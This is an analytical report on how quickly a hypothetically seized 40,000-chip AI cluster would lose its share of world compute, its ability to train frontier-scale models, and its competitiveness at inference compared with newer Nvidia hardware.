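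Customers want more compute than they can get. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, while OpenAI's spending has been tripling annually.

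The two companies' growth is limited evidence of how fast the world total is growing. Together they used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so for a few years they can expand by taking capacity that others would have used. Epoch AI expects them to run out of such capacity, after which their growth would depend on how many chips the industry can make.

Strong demand and sites already under construction make a sharp slowdown in compute growth unlikely in 2027. By 2028, the financing and power needed to grow 2.5 times a year look very large, and growth closer to a doubling each year seems at least as plausible. At that slower rate, the cluster's share would halve every eleven months.

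### What a stalled build-out would do

Most kinds of stall would still leave the world stock growing. The cases below all start from an estimated stock of 53 million H100e at the end of 2026. They assume that performance per dollar keeps rising 49 percent a year and that the cluster loses 5 percent of its chips annually.

| From 2027 onward | World stock at end of 2028 (million H100e) | Cluster's share at end of 2028 | Time for the share to halve, from end of 2026 |
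|---|---|---|---|
| Additions keep growing 2.5× a year | 340 | 0.025% | 8 months |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level | 175 | 0.05% | 12 months |
| Compute sold per year stays at its 2026 level | 119 | 0.07% | 17 months |
| Spending halves, then stays there | 114 | 0.075% | 19 months |
| Makers only replace failed chips | 53 | 0.16% | 13.5 years |

If companies kept their spending flat, the cluster's share would still halve within a year. The same money would buy better chips, so one year's purchases would add nearly as much compute as all earlier sales combined. Even if spending fell by half, the world's stock of compute would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year. The slowest case in the earlier table therefore already corresponds to a severe slump. Chip prices would probably also fall in a slump, so the amount of compute sold would drop by less than spending.

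The half-life of the cluster's share also stops being constant if the world stock stops growing exponentially. If makers sold 33 million H100e every year, the stock would take 1.6 years to double from 53 million and another 3.2 years to double again. The cluster's share would fall slowly after a long plateau in sales, but it would have lost most of its value before the plateau began. By the end of 2026, the share has already fallen from 0.5 percent to less than 0.2 percent.

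The cluster would keep its share of world compute for long only in the last case, in which the world just maintains its fleet. Companies would have to cut their purchases by more than 90 percent, since replacing 5 percent of 53 million H100e takes under 3 million H100e a year. Nothing in the 2026 data suggests a cut that large.

### The cluster compared with national totals

Epoch AI also estimates, from customs records and domestic production figures, that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China. If the same proportions held at the end of 2025, the United States had about 14 million H100e and China about 2 million, equal to 144 and 20 reference clusters. Smuggled chips complicate the Chinese figure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China illegally by then,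 with a middle estimate of 660,000. Smugglers may therefore have moved more than six times as much compute as the seizure would yield.

The cluster looks more substantial when compared with other single sites. The largest known AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.5 million H100e. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of that capacity, or about 105,000 H100e, almost exactly the size of the reference cluster.

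The seizure would matter most among the remaining countries. Together they had about 18 percent of the compute, or 3.6 million H100e, at the end of 2025, and the cluster would have been nearly 3 percent of that. It could significantly but briefly change the standing of a government with few chips of its own. If those countries kept their combined share while the world stock grew 2.5-fold each year, the cluster would make up only 0.15 percent of their compute after three years.

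The comparison with China changes almost as quickly, even on pessimistic assumptions about Chinese supply. If China's stock grew only 1.5 times a year, it would go from 20 times the cluster's size to nearly 80 times in three years. If it grew as fast as the world's stock, it would be more than 360 times the cluster's size by then. The cluster would keep its relative size only against a stock that also received no new chips, such as the A800s and H800s that China could no longer buy after October 2023. Even then, the ratio would change if one stock's chips failed faster than the other's.

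## How long the cluster can train models near the frontier

When seized, the reference cluster could match the largest training run publicly known at the time in about three months. Its speed can only fall after that, so how long it can keep up with the frontier depends on how fast developers enlarge their runs.

### Training time on the reference cluster

A run's training time is its size divided by the speed that the cluster sustains, which is its peak speed multiplied by utilization, the fraction of the peak achieved on useful work. Each of the cluster's 40,000 chips can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At 35 percent utilization, the cluster delivers

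40,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

or about 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, produced Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

Training at 16-bit precision reduces rounding errors but halves the speed of each chip compared with 8-bit. The cluster would then deliver 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and need almost five and a half months for a run the size of Grok 4's. Developers who train in 8-bit usually keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision, so a real run would proceed at a speed between the 8-bit and 16-bit rates.

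Utilization matters nearly as much. At 45 percent, the 90-day run would take 70 days, and at 25 percent it would take 126. Keeping tens of thousands of chips synchronized is difficult, and a state that has just taken over a foreign company's site may not have people who can do it.

### A target that keeps growing

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this by using more chips, buying better ones and training for longer, but the holder of a seized cluster has a fixed stock of chips and can only train for longer.

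The table shows how long the reference cluster would need for each year's frontier run if the 2025 run took it 90 days, assuming 8-bit training and no attrition.

| Yearly growth of frontier runs | 2025 run | 2026 run | 2027 run | 2028 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 90 days | 6 months | 12 months | 2 years |
| 3× | 90 days | 9 months | 2.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 5× | 90 days | 15 months | 6.2 years | 31 years |

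Chip failures make the long runs even longer. If 5 percent of the chips fail each year and each run starts at the end of its year, the 15-month run takes 16 months and the 6.2-year run takes more than eight years. The cluster would never finish the 31-year run, because everything it could compute before its last chip failed would equal about 19.5 years of work at its original speed.

The starting point also favors the cluster, because Grok 4 was almost six months old at the end of 2025. If frontier training runs were growing fivefold a year, they would have roughly doubled in size by then, and every training time in the table would roughly double too.

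### Whether runs still grow fivefold a year

The long-run trend is well established, but it is a weak guide to 2026 because developers have mostly stopped publishing the size of their training runs. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that outside estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough estimate.

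The few figures available for 2026 suggest slower growth. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about twice the estimate for Grok 4, a model more than a year older. The trend would have predicted more than five times as much.

Anthropic's runs appear to be smaller. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a December 2026 release of pretraining results by Anthropic's chief science officer as stating that the company's frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less. That total includes both pretraining, the initial and usually largest stage of training, and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and software rewards its successes.

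Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Nesov guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0, an earlier version of Anthropic's strongest public model, and about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the company's next large pretraining run. The next table shows what runs of these sizes would require of the reference cluster.

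| Run | Size (FLOP) | Source of the figure | Time at 8-bit | Time at 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | up to 10²⁶ | Anthropic | up to 17 days | up to 33 days |
| Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | Nesov's guess | 50 days | 3.3 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate | 83 days | 5.4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 10²⁷ | New York Times | 5.4 months | 11 months |
| Anthropic's next large run | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | Nesov's guess | 8 months | 16 months |

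Nesov's guesses are for 16-bit operations, so the last column matches them better. If the guesses are right, Anthropic's next step is a fivefold increase, though it may have taken longer than a year.

Growth since mid-2025 therefore looks closer to twofold than fivefold, but the figures come from different sources and methods, and their errors are too large to rule out fivefold growth. Developers also have the hardware to return to the trend quickly. At 35 percent utilization, the largest data center of late 2026 could complete about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about eight times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

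Frontier developers might instead choose to hold back. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining results and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. According to Nesov, Anthropic has already delayed its next large pretraining run to January 2027. A lasting agreement of this kind would help the holder of a frozen stock of chips, since the cluster could keep computing while the frontier stayed in place.

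### Why a very long run defeats itself

A holder might accept a training run of several years if it had no other way to reach the frontier. But training methods improve every year, and developers choose most of them before a run begins. By the time a long run ended, a shorter one that started later with better methods could have produced a better model.

Suppose the holder wants the best possible model by a fixed date, *D* years away. It waits, then trains for the last *L* years. If methods become *m* times more efficient each year, the run's effective compute, meaning its physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, is proportional to

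*L* × *m*^(*D* − *L*)

A longer run adds operations but starts with older methods. The product is largest when

*L* = 1 ÷ ln *m*

Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, which gives a best training run length of 0.91 years, or 11 months. It calculates a shorter limit of 8.6 months for commercial developers, because they can also buy better hardware if they wait, and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. The holder of a frozen stock of chips gains nothing from new hardware, so it can reasonably train for somewhat longer.

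For example, a holder with two years could start training at once, or wait one year and train during the second. Waiting would halve the number of operations, but better methods would make each operation three times as effective, for 1.5 times the effective compute. With six years, training only in the sixth, using methods improved 243-fold, would give about 40 times the effective compute of starting at once and training for all six.

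Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress range from twofold to sixfold a year, so the best length for a training run on a fixed stock of chips could be anywhere from 17 months down to less than seven. This calculation assumes that the holder can learn the new methods. If developers kept them secret, the holder would gain little by waiting to start a run, but would fall further behind in other ways.

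Developers can also change methods partway through a project. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining from earlier versions of a model, which would let them add improvements without starting over. A holder could do the same by running a long project as a series of shorter ones. That would recover some of the loss, though each operation performed with the old methods would still have contributed less than a later one.

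If runs are limited to 11 months, the largest one worth attempting on the reference cluster is about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 8-bit precision, or 10²⁷ at 16-bit. Starting from 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2025, the frontier would pass the 8-bit figure in about 10 months if it grew fivefold a year, 14 months if it grew threefold, and 23 months if it doubled.

Commercial developers are also approaching a limit on the useful length of training runs. Epoch AI found in a sample of 38 models that the duration of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, longer runs would stop being worthwhile around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

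### The largest sites since 2024

A site with 100,000 H100e was the largest AI data center in the world in September 2024. By the time of the seizure in the reference scenario, the largest site had almost five times that capacity. The table tracks the largest site over time in Epoch AI's data, with later figures for Colossus 2, and compares each site with the reference cluster before attrition.

| Date | Largest site | H100e | Reference cluster as a share of it |
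|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 | 100% |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 | 50% |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 33% |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | 27% |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 21% |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 | 20% |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 14% |
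| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 13% |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1.1 million | 9% |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 7% |
| January 2028, projected | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | 3% |

The record has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI estimated that rate from only ten record-holding data points. When it varied their sizes and dates to reflect its uncertainty, most of the resulting rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

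Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site doubled in size between early April and mid-June 2026, when SpaceX added at least 220,000 GB300 processors. That one expansion added more than five times as many chips as the host state would have seized. Epoch AI expects the record for site size to grow little beyond Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several larger sites are due to open.

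These comparisons show what developers could train at one site, which may be more than they actually train there. A company can split a data center among several jobs or use most of it for inference. As GPT-6 Astra suggests, a developer's largest run may use only part of what its sites could deliver. A company can also link several sites for one run, though Epoch AI describes this as uncommon and so far demonstrated only below frontier scale.

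Huawei's Horinger site is a closer match for the reference cluster. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out which Huawei chips would have filled the buildings. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Each 910C is equivalent to 0.76 H100e, and the whole site comes to about 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

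Horinger's capacity was about 7 percent of Colossus 2's when Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100e, and it is about 5.5 percent of the November 2026 figure of 1.5 million. The 105,000 H100e given above for Horinger is too high because it applies the 7 percent to Colossus 2's later size.

Horinger had about 19,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so a state that seized the reference cluster then would have had five times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that another building will raise Horinger's total to 104,000 by late December 2026, when the seized cluster would have about 95,000 left. A developer that can keep adding chips would overtake the seized cluster within about a year, even if those chips are much weaker than Nvidia's.

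The clusters that could be seized are also getting larger. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE, which G42 owns and OpenAI plans to use, will have 2 million H100e by January 2028. That would be 20 times the size of the reference cluster and more than half the size of the projected largest cluster.

### Compute for a whole developer

Each leading developer has many sites, so comparing the cluster with a single site understates the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column compares the reference cluster with the middle estimate.

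| Developer | H100e, middle estimate | 90 percent interval | Reference cluster as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 6% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 6% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 8% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 10% |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 16% |

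OpenAI's figure has the strongest evidence because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The 2025 capacity works out to about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, the same as for the reference cluster. Google's and Meta's figures are harder to estimate because both companies also use their chips for other purposes, such as serving cloud customers and recommending content.

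At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e, almost exactly the size of the cluster the host state would seize two years later. OpenAI then roughly quadrupled its compute in each of the next two years. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI thought another fourfold increase was likely. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, and the seized cluster would equal 1.4 percent of that total.

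### Experiments and final runs

Only part of a developer's compute goes into the final training runs that produce its finished models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. In 2024, most of the research compute went to experiments and other work outside the final runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers.

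Most of the experiments are smaller runs that test a change before anyone spends months of compute on it, because many changes fail. Researchers might train a series of small models with a new design, measure how well each predicts text, and use the trend to forecast the result at full size. Developers also run existing models to produce synthetic data, meaning practice text and solved problems for later models. Reinforcement learning needs further compute because the model must attempt each task many times before training can reward the better attempts.

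Experiments can multiply the time a holder needs. If a quarter of its research compute goes into the final run, a model that takes 90 days of final training would require the whole cluster for a year, with nothing left for inference. If the next year's run were five times as large and needed experiments in the same proportion, the project would take about five years.

Anthropic's small runs suggest that the final run can be a much smaller part of the total. If the company used half its end-of-2025 compute for research, as OpenAI did, and achieved 35 percent utilization, it could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, enough for 130 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The reference cluster could complete 22. Both numbers are probably too high because experiments often run less efficiently than large training runs, but the gap between them would remain.

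A latecomer can skip some of this work by copying published designs and not repeating experiments whose results are already known. How much it can skip depends on what the leading labs reveal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making three measurements public, including how compute is allocated. Such figures would show outsiders how much research went into a finished model, but they would not give the cluster's holder the methods that research produced.

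### Training one good model

A state may not need to lead and might instead want a single capable model that it controls, trained on data it has chosen, for its ministries or armed forces. The size of the training run is then fixed, and the cluster can handle it for years. Even after five years of 5 percent attrition, the cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit that Anthropic gives for most of its 2026 models, in about three weeks.

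The Chinese company DeepSeek set some precedent for doing well with limited hardware when it trained competitive models on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. backslashN concluded from Anthropic's figures that international agreements based on monitoring compute would be harder to enforce, because clusters too small to attract attention might be able to train dangerous models soon, or even already.

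Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He estimated that new pretraining methods that appeared in 2026 tripled effective compute, so training a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with them, compared with 3 × 10²⁶ without. The reference cluster could handle either run, and the larger one would take little more than three months even at 16-bit precision.

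If these guesses are roughly right, the holder probably has enough compute to train such a model. The data, the staff and the methods that Anthropic developed with about twelve times as much compute would be harder to obtain. A holder that repeated the training run without them would get a weaker model from the same number of operations. It might do better to fine-tune an open-weight model.

A state that wants its own model and has no rival to outpace can also wait. Over two years the cluster would lose about a tenth of its chips. If training methods improved threefold a year and the holder could learn them, each operation on the remaining chips would accomplish nine times as much by the end of that period.

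## How far older chips fall behind at running models

Operators commonly train new models on their newest chips and move the older ones to inference, which divides easily among separate machines. Old chips remain useful there, as Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs show, but they are less competitive than many people expect because Nvidia's newer systems have improved far more at running large models than at raw arithmetic. The GB300, a B300-class processor in a 72-chip rack, has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but about 25 times its capacity for agentic inference, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). The gap is much narrower for small models, short prompts and work that isn't urgent.

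### Reading the prompt and producing tokens

Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Arithmetic speed usually limits this phase. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter (one the model uses for that token).

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, has about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested it on coding-agent work with a median prompt of 88,000 tokens. Reading such a prompt takes about 2 × 49 billion × 88,000 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ operations, plus somewhat more for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. At half their peak speeds, an H100 would need about nine seconds and a B300 about three and a half. Servers shorten the wait by splitting the work among several chips, but the speed ratio between the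 generations stays close to the ratio of their H100e ratings.

The second phase, decode, produces the answer one token at a time. For each token the chips must read all the active parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* give the figures for GLM-5, another Chinese open-weight model, which reads 42 gigabytes per token if it stores parameters in 8 bits and 21 gigabytes in 4 bits. A server with eight H200s, a Hopper chip with extra memory, can read 38.4 terabytes per second. One with eight B200s can read 64. The highest possible speeds for a single user are therefore

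H200 server, 8-bit: 38.4 TB/s ÷ 42 GB ≈ 910 tokens per second

B200 server, 4-bit: 64 TB/s ÷ 21 GB ≈ 3,050 tokens per second

The newer server's limit is 3.3 times as high. Faster memory accounts for a factor of 1.7, and the smaller number format for a factor of 2.

Real servers run far below these limits. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the fastest conventional result that SemiAnalysis had recorded for a GLM-5 model was 181 tokens per second, on a GB300 rack. TileRT, a program built to serve one user very quickly, reached 340 on eight B200s. At such speeds, the chips spend much of their time starting and synchronizing small steps of the calculation. SemiAnalysis adds that bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, while memory latency, the delay before a read begins, has not improved. When serving a single user, older chips therefore probably lag less in speed than in bandwidth.

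### Speed for each user against total output

Reading billions of parameters to produce one token for one user leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Servers avoid this by batching requests and using each parameter they read for the whole batch. An H100 can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and an 8-bit parameter needs only two operations per request. By a simple estimate, a batch must reach about 300 requests before arithmetic, rather than memory reads, becomes the limit.

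Larger batches raise total output but slow down each user's responses. Nexithon Technologies quotes results for a Vera Rubin system from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. With five simultaneous requests, each user received 161 tokens per second and the system produced 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, the system produced about 48,900 per second, 61 times as many, but each user received only 32. One request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token, compared with a fifth of a second in the five-request test.

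SemiAnalysis found the same trade-off in a different configuration. Raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

The ratio between an old chip's output and a new one's therefore depends on the speed at which they are compared. At low speeds, both can run large batches. Near the old chip's top speed, its output falls sharply, so the ratio becomes very large, and beyond that speed the old chip cannot do the job. Vendors' claims of "up to" some large multiple usually come from comparisons at the high end of this speed range.

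### What newer generations changed

The table gives Nvidia's specifications, rounded. Rubin's memory, bandwidth, 4-bit speed and link figures are Nvidia's projections from before the chip shipped in volume, and its power figure is approximate.

| | A100 | H100 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2 | 3.35 | 8 | 22 |
| 8-bit speed (H100e) | 0.32 | 1 | about 2.5 | about 8.8 |
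| 4-bit speed (10¹⁵ operations per second) | no 4-bit floating point | no 4-bit floating point | about 15 | 35, or up to 50 with data compression |
| Chips in one fast-linked group, usual products | 8 | 8 | 8 or 72 | 72 |
| Link speed per chip (TB/s) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Power per chip (kW) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | about 2 |

The 25-fold gap mostly reflects how memory size, number formats and links work together on very large models. Differences in arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth are far too small to explain it, and judged by bandwidth alone, older chips would hold up well at inference. The A100 has a third of the H100's arithmetic speed but 60 percent of its bandwidth, and the H100 has about 40 percent of the B300's arithmetic speed and bandwidth.

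**Memory size.** A server has to hold the model's parameters and the key-value cache, which stores the model's calculations for every conversation in progress so that it doesn't have to reread the whole conversation before each reply. The parameters take up a fixed amount of space, so any extra memory goes to the cache. A B300 has 50 percent more memory than a B200, but Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 server running DeepSeek V4 Pro had room for nearly twice as much conversation, 43 million tokens against 22 million. The B300 server handled 384 agent sessions at once with 91 percent of the earlier text it needed already in its fast memory. The B200 server handled 196 sessions with only 73 percent there, and fetched most of the rest from slower ordinary memory.

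V4 Pro does not fit on a single server with eight H100s. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up at least 800 gigabytes, and the server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the operator must spread the model over two or more servers.

Halving the bits in each number halves the memory it occupies and the data the chip must read. The A100 lacks hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and Hopper chips lack hardware for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. Older chips can still store parameters in 4 bits and convert them just before use. This saves memory and bandwidth, but the arithmetic still runs at the larger format's slower rate. The B300 performs 4-bit operations about three times as fast as 8-bit ones.

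**Rack-scale links.** Most of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. This saves arithmetic but makes batching less effective. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about 3 percent of its parameters for each token, so in a batch of 300 requests an average expert handles about nine. Fully using the chips' arithmetic units would take a batch of roughly 10,000, but eight chips rarely have enough memory for that many conversations.

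A 72-chip rack can spread the experts out so that each chip holds a few of them and processes tokens from every user in the rack. The chips have to exchange data at every layer, which is practical only over very fast links. A B200 running DeepSeek R1, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack, according to a SemiAnalysis measurement quoted in Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an investor's essay.

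### Epoch AI's index and the share of inference capacity

Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index on November 9, 2026, because comparing chips by arithmetic speed missed most of these gains. The index, which Epoch AI's Jason Li (2026) presents in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. It estimates how much a chip can produce, in GB300-equivalents, on a fixed set of agentic work. These are modeled figures, so a real installation with poor software could do considerably worse.

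The reference cluster's rating on the index depends on how its chips are installed. The index rates a GB300 in a 72-chip rack at about 1.9 times a B300 in an eight-chip server, although both use the same silicon. For agentic work, the cluster's 40,000 chips would equal about 1 million H100s in racks, but a little over 500,000 in eight-chip servers. Measured by arithmetic speed, they equal 100,000 H100s in either setup.

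Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with chip sales to compare the 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity with the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute. If few chips were retired during the year, new chips added 3.6 units of inference capacity for every existing unit, but only 1.6 units of compute. Each H100e added was therefore about 2.25 times as useful for agentic inference as the average existing H100e.

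A frozen stock's share of inference capacity falls correspondingly faster. With 5 percent attrition, the earlier formula gives

*T* = ln 2 ÷ (ln 4.6 − ln 0.95) ≈ 0.44 years,

a half-life of 5.3 months, compared with 8.3 months for the share of compute. After one year the holder would keep 21 percent of its original share of inference capacity and 37 percent of its original share of compute. After two years it would keep 4 percent and 13 percent.

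A single year is weak evidence for a lasting trend, and part of the growth looks like a one-time change. In 2025 and 2026 buyers added Blackwell chips to a world stock that still contained many Hoppers, which brought in 4-bit arithmetic, far more memory and 72-chip racks all at once. The step from B300 to Rubin is more even. Rubin has the same amount of memory and the same number of chips in a rack, with 2.75 times the bandwidth, 3.5 times the 8-bit speed and twice the link speed. A Rubin chip should therefore produce roughly three times as much output as a GB300 on most work, close to the ratio of their H100e ratings. Growth in inference capacity would then slow toward the growth rate of compute. A larger rack such as Kyber could widen the gap between the two again.

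A B300 cluster in 72-chip racks should therefore lose less ground to Rubin than Hopper lost to Blackwell. A B300 cluster in eight-chip servers is already almost twofold behind the GB300 on large models, and Rubin's gains will add to that gap.

### What the benchmarks measured

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that covers Nvidia chips from the A100 to Vera Rubin as well as several competitors. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists measures including tokens per second per chip and per megawatt, joules per token, and cost per million tokens. Anyone can inspect the settings and logs behind each result.

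In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which imitates the work of coding agents. Its staff recorded 393 of their own sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, removed the content, and replayed them with the same lengths, pauses and bursts of helper agents. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median output was 413 tokens, about 1/200 the length of the median prompt. Performance on this kind of workload depends heavily on how much earlier conversation a server can keep in memory.

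The clearest comparison across generations uses Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 using 4-bit numbers delivered 12 times the performance of an H100 per dollar of the total cost of owning and running the hardware. By contrast, Epoch AI calculates that GB300s sold in late 2025 offered only 2.3 times as much raw compute per dollar as H100s and H200s.

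The gaps on other benchmarks are also well above tenfold. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, built AgentPerf to count how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt while meeting set targets for speed and time to first response. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reported a 20-fold lead for the GB300 over Hopper on that benchmark. Nvidia calculated from SemiAnalysis data that the GB300 rack delivers up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reported Nvidia's own measurement comparing the GB300 rack with its successor, Vera Rubin.

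| Comparison | Measure | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack and H100 | Agentic capacity per chip | about 25× | Epoch AI's model |
| GB300 rack and H100 | Agentic capacity per watt of chip power | about 12× | Epoch AI's ratio, adjusted for power |
| GB300 and Hopper | AgentPerf benchmark | 20× | Artificial Analysis, reported by Mujtaba |
| B300 and H100, on Qwen3.5 | Performance per dollar | 12× | SemiAnalysis |
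| GB300 rack and Hopper | Throughput per megawatt | up to 50× | Nvidia, using SemiAnalysis data |
| Vera Rubin and GB300 rack | Throughput per megawatt | up to 30× | Nvidia's own measurement |

The two "up to" figures are upper limits, and the 30-fold one needs particular caution. Rubin's specifications suggest about a twofold gain per watt, so a 30-fold gain must come from a workload or speed at which the GB300 performs unusually badly. Such workloads exist, and customers may pay well for them, but the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. The 12-fold and 20-fold results better indicate how far Hopper has fallen behind on agentic work.

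These comparisons reflect software as well as hardware. Wing's essay mentions an AMD chip whose output on Qwen3.5 rose 19-fold between February and May 2026 after three changes to an open-source program. The software company doubleAI claims in *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) that its tuning made Nvidia's B200s faster than every comparable published GB300 setup on one DeepSeek model. Hopper lags partly because programmers have spent less time tuning the newest models for it.

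### Where older chips hold up

How far older chips fall behind depends most on model size. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on a single eight-chip B200 server. Quilici and colleagues report that Hopper chips struggle to serve it to agents, which they attribute to both its size and a lack of tuning. On MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters, ordinary B200 and B300 servers delivered more per dollar than the 72-chip racks, and the best results came from pairs of B300s. A model that fits on two chips gains little from links among 72, and the racks cost more.

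With smaller models, even the ranking of chip generations can change. Nexithon Technologies cites guidance from Amazon's cloud business that compares other Nvidia chips with the L4, a small inference card. The H200 produced 3.8 times as many tokens as the L4 at 3.5 times the cost. The cheaper L40S produced 2.5 times as many at 1.7 times the cost, which made it the best value for many mid-sized models. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) similarly observes that, across the wider market, the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

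How far an older chip falls behind also depends on how many users it serves at once. Quilici and colleagues found that when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, the H200 was competitive with the B200 in performance per dollar with few simultaneous sessions. At higher loads, the H200 ran out of fast memory. Moving the overflow to ordinary memory kept the server running, but delays became unreasonable as the number of users grew.

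Long prompts make the problem worse because each conversation takes up more cache. An H100 has memory for many more users when they ask a chatbot questions of a few hundred tokens than when they use a coding agent with a history of 88,000 tokens. Within the Blackwell generation, the effect is modest. Wccftech reported tests in which the GB300 rack led the GB200 rack by up to 1.5 times on long prompts where response time mattered.

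Batch jobs suit older chips because nobody is waiting for each answer. A ministry could translate an archive or sort a million forms overnight, and a 30-second wait for the first token would do no harm. The chips still need enough memory for a large batch, so they suit this work best when the model is small or the documents are short.

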